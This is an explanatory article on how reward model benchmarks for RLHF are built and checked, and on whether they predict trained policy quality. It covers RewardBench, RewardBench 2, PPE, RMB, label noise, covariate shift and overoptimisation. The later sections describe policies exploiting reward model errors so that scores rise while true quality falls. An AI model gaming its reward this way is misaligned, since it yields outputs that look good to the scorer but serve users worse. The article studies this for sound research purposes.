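# Benchmarks for reward models that predict policy performance: construction, validity and transfer across domains and policy families

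## What a reward model benchmark is meant to predict

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy. When the scores stand in for human judgement, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with responses whose order of quality is known. Developers run candidate reward models on it to try to predict, before any training, which one would produce the best policy.

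A reward model estimates the true quality of a response, called the ground truth reward. Developers need this estimate because usually nobody can compute the ground truth itself. To study the gap between the estimate and the ground truth, researchers often simulate the ground truth with a stronger reward model or a program that checks answers.

### From preference pairs to scores

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator, human or AI, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training loss from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

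$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

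If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss. A raw score of 7 from one reward model is therefore not comparable to a 7 from another, and benchmarks mostly measure how a reward model ranks responses.

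The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into a single number. Developers can also use an ordinary language model as a judge by giving it instructions, a prompt and two responses to compare. Training needs a number for each response, so developers must convert the judge's pairwise verdicts into scores. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges on human critiques, does this with a tournament in which a response drops out after two losses. Each response's final rank becomes a reward between 0 and 1.

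### Two uses: selection and training

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler use. The policy writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_j).$$

No training takes place. The policy's parameters stay as they were, and the cost is $N$ responses in place of one.

Policy gradient training does change the parameters. At each step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with a baseline, roughly what the policy earns on average for that prompt, and shifts the parameters so that responses above the baseline become more probable and responses below it less so. In symbols, the update is proportional to

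$$A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$, and $A$, the advantage, is the score minus the baseline. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 1, so the first gets an advantage of +2, the last −2, and the middle two have no effect. The algorithms that recur in this field are PPO (proximal policy optimisation), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). They differ mainly, as Lambert explains, in how they estimate the advantage and how they keep each update small. PPO trains a further large model for the first of these jobs.

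Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly, errors included. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the full objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{S}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

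Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to increase its reward. The penalty slows but does not rule out overoptimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the ground truth reward stalls or falls.

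### Why developers want a forecast

The obvious way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this the ultimate test: "Does the reward model lead to good post-RLHF language model performance?" *EnGRICH* ran GRPO for 100 steps in each of four conditions, changing only the reward model and keeping the prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget the same. It then graded the resulting policies with evaluators independent of those reward models.

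Four conditions are manageable, but forty would not be for most developers. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because of cost. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of scores. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a cheaper substitute for policy gradient training that uses a fixed set of preference pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes over six days. The choice of reward model clearly mattered. The best of the nine raised the model's Arena score from 1178 to 1216, while four left it slightly below its starting score, though by margins within the noise.

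Testing a reward model on a benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the time to test an 8-billion-parameter reward model at about eight minutes. Lambert reports that one reinforcement learning run for the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because that run used automatic answer checks as its reward and a much larger policy, but nobody repeats a run of that size for every candidate reward model.

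Testing a reward model directly, by training a policy with it, is expensive. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the result also depends on the algorithm, the compute and the other settings of the training run, and that nobody knew which of these mattered most. A benchmark score comes from the reward model alone, so it can at best predict how that reward model will do in training set-ups similar to those where someone has checked the prediction.

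### Ranking accuracy

Nearly all benchmarks report some form of ranking accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model scores the better response above the worse one or ones. For $M$ items, each with a prompt $x_i$, a better response $y_i^{+}$ and a set $W_i$ of worse responses,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > \max_{y \in W_i} r(x_i, y) \Big],$$

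where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Take four items with one worse response each:

| Item | Score of better response | Score of worse response | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | 1.7 | −0.6 | yes |

The accuracy is 3/4, or 75%. Items 1 and 2 count equally, although the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better response an 85% probability of being preferred in item 1 and barely more than 50% in item 2. If item 1 had two more worse responses, with scores of 1.5 and 2.4, the second would outscore the better response. The item would then fail, and accuracy would fall to 50% with no change in the reward model. Random scores get 50% of pairs right but only 25% of the four-response items that Malik and colleagues use, so accuracies from the two formats can't be compared directly.

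Razin and colleagues define accuracy with respect to a distribution over pairs of responses, so a reward model's accuracy depends on the prompts and responses used to measure it.

### Prompts, responses, labels and the policy's own output

Whoever builds a benchmark chooses which prompts to include, where the responses come from, and who or what decides which response is better. Malik and colleagues took most of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots and collected responses from 20 different models. Depending on the domain, their labels came from checking programs, language models, majority votes among sampled answers, or manual review. Frick and colleagues built one set of 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users and another of questions with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model. A reward model can do well on one of these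 sets and poorly on the other, because people do not always vote for the correct answer.

The central difficulty is the choice of responses. A response is on-policy if it was sampled from the policy now in training, and off-policy if it came from any other source. Policy gradient training applies the reward model only to on-policy responses. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs, but not the dataset's responses or preference labels. The policy generated new responses, and an open reward model scored them. Most benchmarks, starting with RewardBench in 2024, contain responses that other models wrote. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on such a benchmark may mislead when its prompts or responses differ much from those the reward model will score in training.

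Best-of-N has a milder version of the problem. The reward model still scores the policy's own responses, but the policy stands still, so a developer could sample from it once and build test items out of the result. In training the policy changes at every step, and a response that was on-policy at the start is off-policy later on. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Malik and colleagues also call a reward model "on-policy" when it shares a base model and training history with the policy, which has nothing to do with where the responses came from.)

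### Levels and orders

Researchers test whether a benchmark predicts downstream performance by correlating reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the responses each model yields in best-of-N sampling or after training. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired values lie to a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orderings of the reward models agree.

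Both ignore a uniform drop in scores, and this matters for any claim about generalisation. Suppose three reward models, A, B and C, have these accuracies:

- Everyday chat: A 90%, B 80%, C 70%.
- Legal questions: A 70%, B 60%, C 50%.

Every reward model has lost 20 points, and C is at chance level if the items are pairs. None of the three generalises well from chat to law, but their ranking is unchanged, and both correlations between the two lines of scores equal 1. If the legal scores were instead 88%, 89% and 70%, no reward model would have lost more than two points, but the chat benchmark would have ranked the wrong one first for law.

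Whether a reward model generalises is a separate question from whether a benchmark's ranking of reward models does. A developer deciding whether to trust a reward model at all needs to know how accurate it is on unfamiliar prompts and responses, while one choosing among several needs to know whether their order will hold. The ranking may have to hold in a new domain or for a new policy family (models with a common base model and training history). In either case, the order that finally matters is that of the policies the reward models produce. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also separates the generalisation of reward models from whether evaluation metrics reflect real use. It reports that many reward models still struggle when the domain or the difficulty of the questions changes, but this alone does not establish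 whether rankings hold.

Malik and colleagues provide a real case close to the toy example. They ran 17 of their own reward models on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2. All 17 scored lower on the newer benchmark, by 15 to 32 points, yet the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97. Part of the drop must come from the move to four responses per item. The correlation is also inflated by the very low scores of three models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences, though it is still about 0.90 among the other 14. But the top scorer on RewardBench is not the top scorer on RewardBench 2, so a developer who simply picked the highest score would have chosen a different reward model on each.

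## Prompts, labels and item formats

Until 2024, developers usually checked a new reward model on leftover pairs from earlier RLHF projects, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies or OpenAI's on summaries. Annotators disagreed so often about these pairs that accuracy peaked at 60% to 70%, and several newer preference datasets had no test set at all. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark to fill this gap.

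### Pairs with a known reason

RewardBench has 2,985 items, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Lambert and colleagues wanted a verifiable reason for each preference, so they mostly reused tests in which one answer was better by design. For ordinary chat, they paired answers from models of very different strength, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker Alpaca 7B. For harder chat, they used pairs in which the rejected response reads well but answers a slightly different question. The code items pair a working program with a buggy copy that often differs by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). In most of the safety items the chosen response is a refusal, but for 250 prompts that merely sound dangerous it is an answer.

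Pairs like these are easy to label, but a reward model can sometimes get them right for the wrong reason. In the maths items, a human wrote the chosen solution and a language model wrote the rejected one, so a reward model that had learned to recognise human prose could in principle pass without checking any steps. The easy items also left little room for improvement, as several reward models scored above 98% on ordinary chat in the first round of results. Lambert and colleagues had not yet tested whether RewardBench scores predict anything about trained policies, which they call "a crucial next step" in their conclusion.

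### Sampled errors in place of planted ones

Frick and colleagues objected that planted errors do not look like the errors a policy makes in training. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. For the part with checkable answers, they let language models make their own mistakes:

1. They took five existing tests with automatic marking: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instruction following).
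2. A language model wrote 32 responses to each of up to 500 prompts per test. The researchers repeated this with four models, among them Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini.
3. Each test's verifier, a program that checks answers, marked every response right or wrong.
4. The researchers discarded prompts on which all 32 responses were right or all were wrong, because no reward model could make a difference there. With a few exceptions they also discarded prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right.
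5. From what remained they drew up to 128 prompts per model and test.

This left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. The 10% rule is meant to catch lucky guesses. If only two of 32 responses to a multiple-choice question are right, the model was probably guessing, and the reasoning behind the correct letter may be nonsense. A reward model could reasonably give such a response a low score, but this would count as a mistake because the verifier marks the response correct.

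The other part of PPE is 16,038 response pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues drew them from 50,000 comparisons after removing duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. The votes came from 6,120 people, and a little over half of the prompts are in English. The responses came from 20 popular, strong models. The researchers favoured models that had been through RLHF because they expected those to be harder to tell apart.

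Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed *RMB* for greater breadth. They sorted prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, because people want different things from a summary, a short story and a reply to someone in distress. They took most prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and dropped those that a weak model already handled well. Fourteen models from all levels of the public leaderboards generated the responses.

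For each prompt in *RMB*, GPT-4 Turbo listed up to five features that a good response should have, then scored each response from 1 to 5 by how many of them it found. Two responses became a pair if their scores differed, but by less than 2.5 points. A response that outscored at least two others became the winner of a best-of-N item, with the lower-scoring responses as losers. The paper's tables add up to 17,131 pairs and 3,786 best-of-N items from 3,155 prompts.

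### Six domains, six ways to label

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that were new to every reward model. About 70% came from unreleased conversations in the WildChat project. The researchers checked the prompts against twenty widely used language model evaluations and made sure no overlap remained. They then cut about 3,000 candidate prompts to 1,865 items in six domains.

| Domain | Items | What makes a response correct | How the researchers labelled it |
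|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the constraint, then a person checked the item |
| Maths | 183 | Its final answer is right | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a person checked the item |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | GPT-4o applied the rubric, then a person checked the item |
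| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | By design: rejected responses answer an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | The researchers wrote the items with some help from AI |

Outside the Ties domain, every item has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a Ties item counts nearly five times as much as a Focus item. Scores in the smaller domains are also noisy. On precise instruction following, many reward models have an accuracy near 40%, which with 160 items gives a standard error of about 4 points. A gap of two or three points there is weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

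The Factuality domain is a small test of Frick and colleagues' objection to planted errors. Some of its incorrect responses contain natural errors, and others come from models instructed to insert subtle ones. The domain was hardest for reward models when all the incorrect responses contained natural errors, so planted errors seem easier to spot. But there were too few responses with natural errors to fill the domain, so Malik and colleagues used both kinds.

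They also had to decide which models should write the responses, because the model a reward model is built on affects its rankings. When they had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts, those built on Llama ranked Llama's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did, and the same held for those built on Qwen and on Tulu. If one model had written most of the correct responses in a benchmark, reward models built on that model would have an unfair advantage.

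To keep a reward model's preference for one model's style from deciding an item, Malik and colleagues rely mainly on variety, using responses from 20 models. The alternative is to take all the responses in an item from one model, as the checkable part of PPE does. The precise instruction following domain of RewardBench 2 does the same, but to keep the responses similar in quality, because otherwise a brilliant response that breaks the constraint might be better than a poor one that obeys it. *RM-Bench* (2024) also uses one model to write both the chosen and the rejected response, and includes each in several styles to test whether a reward model's preference holds when the presentation changes.

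(The listing for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, ICLR, includes a benchmark called *RewardEval*. It is the same paper as *RewardBench 2*, and the abstract differs only in the name.)

### Scoring equally good answers

All of the formats so far assume that one response is best. If someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, though, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a reward model has no reason to prefer either. The Ties domain tests this with prompts that have many correct answers. Let $C$ be the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of wrong ones. The score for an item combines two conditions. The first is ordinary accuracy, with every correct answer above every wrong one:

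$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) > \max_{y \in W} r(x,y).$$

The second compares two distances. The gap between the correct and the wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct answers:

$$\min_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \max_{y \in W} r(x,y) \;>\; \max_{y \in C} r(x,y) - \min_{y \in C} r(x,y).$$

Here are two invented reward models on the rainbow question:

| Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
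|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reward models A and B both rank every correct answer above "brown", so an accuracy score cannot separate them. A has a gap of 1.9 and a spread of 0.6, which meets both conditions. B has a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 5.0, which fails the second. A policy trained on B would gain ten times as much reward by switching from "violet" to "red" as by switching from "brown" to "violet". It would learn to answer "red" every time long before it learned to avoid wrong answers. This is the only part of RewardBench 2 where the size of a score difference matters as well as its sign.

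### What each kind of label gets wrong

A wrong label can do two different kinds of damage. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels on a set of pairs is wrong, at random, and that a reward model's true accuracy is $a$. It then agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, reward models with true accuracies of 85% and 75% score 67.5% and 62.5%, so the gap halves but the order stays the same. In general, random errors at rate $e$ multiply every gap by $1-2e$, which a larger benchmark can make up for. Errors also lower the score that a perfect reward model would get. The blog post *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025) offers a guess that about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. If that is right, a perfect reward model would score about 95%, and a developer who tuned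 a model to score higher would be fitting it to the label errors.

Systematic label errors are worse than random ones because they raise the scores of reward models that share the same bias, and a larger benchmark doesn't remove that advantage. How often a source of labels is wrong therefore matters less than which reward models its errors favour.

Human votes favour length. Frick and colleagues tested a dummy reward model on PPE that simply prefers wordier responses. It agreed with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did. On the pairs with verified answers, the dummy scored 46%, a little below chance. Voters also disagree with one another, and no reward model or judge matched more than 69% of the votes. The votes' departures from verified correctness are not necessarily all error, since a longer answer is often more complete. If a developer aims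 to please the people who vote on Chatbot Arena, their votes are the ground truth by definition.

**Verifiers** do not favour longer responses, but they only work where a program can recognise a right answer, and they check only correctness. They can also get correctness wrong. Malik and colleagues found that exact matching failed on ordinary people's maths questions because answers differed in rounding, units and length. They tried using a small language model as the marker, but it also made mistakes, so they checked every maths item by hand.

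Reward models rank differently on votes than on verified pairs. Among the nine that Frick and colleagues used to train policies, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came second on the verified pairs and eighth on the votes. Neither ranking is a mistake, but a developer's impression of the model would depend heavily on which one they saw.

**Agreement between language models** is the cheapest way to label questions that have no checkable answer. For Factuality, GPT-4o judged the responses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This filter removes many labeling errors, but not those that both models make, and it probably also removes many of the hardest items.

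A language model's verdict can also depend on the question's wording. Malik and colleagues later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge on the finished benchmark, asking it to pick the best response or rate each one. It scored only 73.3% on Factuality, even though its earlier verdicts had agreed with the label on every item left in that domain.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often people agree with labels from a single language model. Three annotators compared a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. For RewardBench the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%, so on helpfulness the automatic labels did no worse than RewardBench's own. (The high figure on harmlessness has a simple explanation: most of RewardBench's safety pairs set a refusal against a harmful answer, which is easy to judge.)

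Zhou and colleagues also tried to filter out the noise by having two large language models vote repeatedly on each pair and giving more weight to pairs with lopsided votes. The reweighted scores were no better at predicting best-of-N results. They suspect that the weighting favoured the easy pairs, which would be a problem for any benchmark that treats agreement between models as a sign of quality.

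When a language model supplies the labels, models from the same family may have an advantage as judges. GPT-4o ranked first overall on *RMB*, whose labels came from GPT-4 Turbo. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different company, scored higher than GPT-4o on helpfulness, so a shared model family explains at most part of GPT-4o's ranking.

**A simulated ground truth**, in the form of a stronger reward model, is common in experiments, although none of these four benchmarks uses one. It can score any number of new responses consistently and at almost no cost, including those that a policy produces halfway through training. However, its errors become part of the definition of quality. If it overrates confident answers, a candidate reward model with the same fault looks accurate, and a policy that learns to sound more confident appears to improve. Because reward models favour responses from related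 models, good results are especially suspect when the candidate comes from the same family as the simulated ground truth.

In practice, the best protection has been having people check the automatic labels, as Malik and colleagues did in three of their domains. *Omni-RewardBench* (2026), which covers text and other kinds of data, also combines automatic labels with human verification.

### More rejected responses per item

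A reward model that scores at random passes an item with $k$ rejected responses with probability $1/(k+1)$, so chance is 50% for pairs and 25% for RewardBench 2. A lower chance level widens the score gap between good and bad reward models. Suppose one reward model recognises the best response in 60% of items and guesses in the rest, while another recognises it in 70%. They score 80% and 85% on pairs, and 70% and 77.5% with four responses. The gap grows from 5 points to 7.5 because fewer guesses succeed. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on *RMB*, where scores on the best-of-N items were lower and more spread out than on the pairs.

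On best-of-N items, a judge that only compares two responses at a time can have a lower chance level than a reward model that scores each response individually. *RMB* counts an item as passed if the judge prefers the winner in a separate comparison with each loser. If an item has three losers, a judge that picks at random passes it one time in eight ($\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12$). A reward model with random scores passes it one time in four, because it scores each response once and any of the four is equally likely to score highest. *RMB*'s best-of-N format therefore penalizes inconsistency more in pairwise judges than in reward models that score responses individually.

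This may partly explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as a judge, did worse than ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, on the best-of-N items. Both scored 66% on the harmlessness pairs, but on the best-of-N items Gemini scored 30% and ArmoRM 50%. Safety rules are another likely cause, because judges sometimes declined to choose between responses to harmful prompts. Malik and colleagues avoid the coin-flip problem in RewardBench 2. A judge either picks one response out of four or rates each from 1 to 10. If the correct response ties with others for the top rating, the judge gets a half, a third or a quarter of a point, which keeps chance accuracy at 25%.

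Hand-checking labels matters more for items with several rejected responses than for pairs, because each added response is another chance for a labeling error. If each rejected response has a 5% chance of being as good as the correct one, 5% of pairs are faulty, compared with 14% of items with three rejected responses ($1 - 0.95^3$).

PPE has 32 responses per prompt, which is closer to how developers use reward models in best-of-N. Frick and colleagues plot how often the highest-scoring of $K$ responses is correct, for every $K$ from 1 to 32. A larger $K$ makes it more likely that the sample includes a correct response, but also that it includes an incorrect one that the reward model scores too highly. On the programming test, many reward models did worse with more responses. A benchmark of pairs would not have shown this, because a response that the reward model overrates may appear only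 once in 20 or 30 samples and still be the one selected.

### Prompts reused from other tests

The verifiable part of PPE takes its prompts from established tests, whose verifiers people already trust. But developers also use these tests to grade finished policies, which can make a reward model benchmark seem to predict policy performance better than it does.

A toy model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a reward model's result on any test is the sum of three independent parts: general skill, with a variance of 1 across reward models; a knack for that test's particular questions, also with a variance of 1; and random error, with a variance of 0.5. If the benchmark and the downstream evaluation use different questions, they have only general skill in common, and the correlation between them is

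$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.4.$$

If the benchmark and the evaluation use the same questions, they also share the knack, and the correlation doubles from 0.4 to $2/2.5 = 0.8$. The benchmark is still no better at predicting policy performance on questions in neither test. These variances are invented, and the real effect may be far smaller, but a high correlation between a benchmark and an evaluation with the same prompts is still hard to interpret.

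Malik and colleagues ran their overlap check for this reason. Shared prompts cannot explain the correlation they report between RewardBench 2 and best-of-N results on tests such as MATH and IFEval. The same comparison would be less convincing for the checkable part of PPE, which contains questions from both tests, or for the original RewardBench, which takes some of its chat items from AlpacaEval, another of their downstream evaluations.

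Benchmark prompts can also leak into the data that reward models learn from. This can change the ranking, because it favours developers who trained on similar material, whether by chance or by choice. Malik and colleagues found a hint of this in the original RewardBench. Its scores correlated closely with RewardBench 2 scores among their own reward models, but less closely among models from other developers. They suggest that some developers had been tuning their models to the older benchmark. The evidence is indirect, because models from other developers also differ in many other ways.

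Frick and colleagues accept that PPE may leak into training data, but say they can collect new votes at any time and build new checkable items from any test that has a verifier. New votes also bring in responses from newer models. RewardBench 2 cannot be renewed in this way. Its prompts were new when Malik and colleagues collected them, but anyone can train on a benchmark after its release, and replacing the items would require repeating much of the manual checking.

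## How training moves the policy away from the benchmark's responses

A benchmark's responses are fixed at release, while a policy's responses change at every training step. If every label on the benchmark is correct and its responses look just like the policy's initial ones, a reward model's score on it is a good measure of how the reward model performs at the first training step. A few hundred steps later, the reward model may be scoring responses unlike any in the benchmark or in its own training data.

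### Covariate shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift, in which the inputs to a model change while the right answer for each input stays the same. In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model to preferences between pairs of responses sampled from the initial policy. They then use it to score the responses of every later policy.

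Suppose that the quality of a response depends only on its length, rising up to 300 words and falling after that. The reward model is too simple to represent a peak, so it can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". The initial policy writes between 100 and 200 words. In that range longer is always better, so the reward model learns this and ranks every pair correctly. More pairs from the same policy would not change what it learns. Training then makes the responses longer, and once they reach 400 to 500 words, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly.

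A second reward model might use the correct ideal length but get one pair in ten wrong at random. A benchmark of early responses would rank it below the first model, with 90% accuracy against 100%. On the late responses it still gets 90%, while the first gets 0%. The shift reverses the ranking here because it changes only the first model's accuracy.

The general argument has the same form. Let $\mathcal{L}_0(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from the initial policy, and $\mathcal{L}_t(\theta)$ its average loss on pairs from the policy at step $t$. Let $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ be the parameters that minimise each loss. By definition,

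$$\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_0) \ge \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t),$$

and the two sides are generally equal only while the policy has not moved. Collecting more preferences on the initial policy's responses brings the reward model closer to $\theta_0$, but training at step $t$ needs $\theta_t$. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training.

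The argument depends on the reward model being unable to represent human preferences exactly. If it could, training it on unlimited data from the initial policy would recover them for every possible response, because a language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. In practice, data is limited, and the responses that matter late in training may be so rare at the start that annotators never see them.

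A theorem by Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, limits how bad the damage can get. They wrote it for a change of domain, but it covers any two distributions of prompts and responses. If $\epsilon_S$ is the reward model's error on the old distribution and $\epsilon_T$ its error on the new one, then

$$\epsilon_T \le \epsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, and $K$ is the fastest rate at which the reward model's score can change as its input changes. The guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the benchmark's responses. Because it is only an upper limit on the error, a developer cannot use it to tell which of two reward models with the same initial error will get worse.

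### A test of the explanation

If covariate shift is the problem, developers should be able to reduce it without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues keep the original pairs but retrain the reward model with a weight on each pair. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

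where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the initial one. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more.

They first tried this on a simple problem that used points in a plane instead of text and a tiny neural network as the reward model. The network was accurate on samples from the initial policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

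For language models, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated ground truth to compare each trained policy's responses with reference responses from the dataset. The table gives the share of each policy's responses that the reward model rated above the reference.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Three corrected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
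| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several training runs. The gains are large on summaries and small on chat, but the weights may not explain much of them. Exact weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. With that exponent, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only about 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed.

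Each corrected round also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, which lets the policy move further from the initial one. In a separate single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the original reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. So the original reward model was still useful further from the initial policy than the standard penalty had let the policy move. The toy experiment, which used exact weights, is better evidence for the covariate-shift explanation than the language model results are.

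### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of how quality changes with distance. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each one and tracked how the large model scored the policy's responses.

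Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fitted the ground truth reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, $\alpha$ drives the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the ground truth reward for best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. It returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance.

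In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could fit the curves for reward models of every size with the same $\alpha$, varying only $\beta$. The fitted curves therefore all meet at $d = 1$, where $\log d = 0$ and $R = \alpha$. Before that point, any two curves differ by at most about 0.37 times the difference in their $\beta$, and after it the gap keeps growing. Comparing those reward models after a very short training run would have shown little difference between them.

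Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in the curves mainly to the policy leaving the distribution that the reward model was trained on, an explanation that Ackermann and colleagues later formalised. If the reward model's score were the ground truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for favourable noise. The ground truth would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would keep rising, so the downturn must have another cause.

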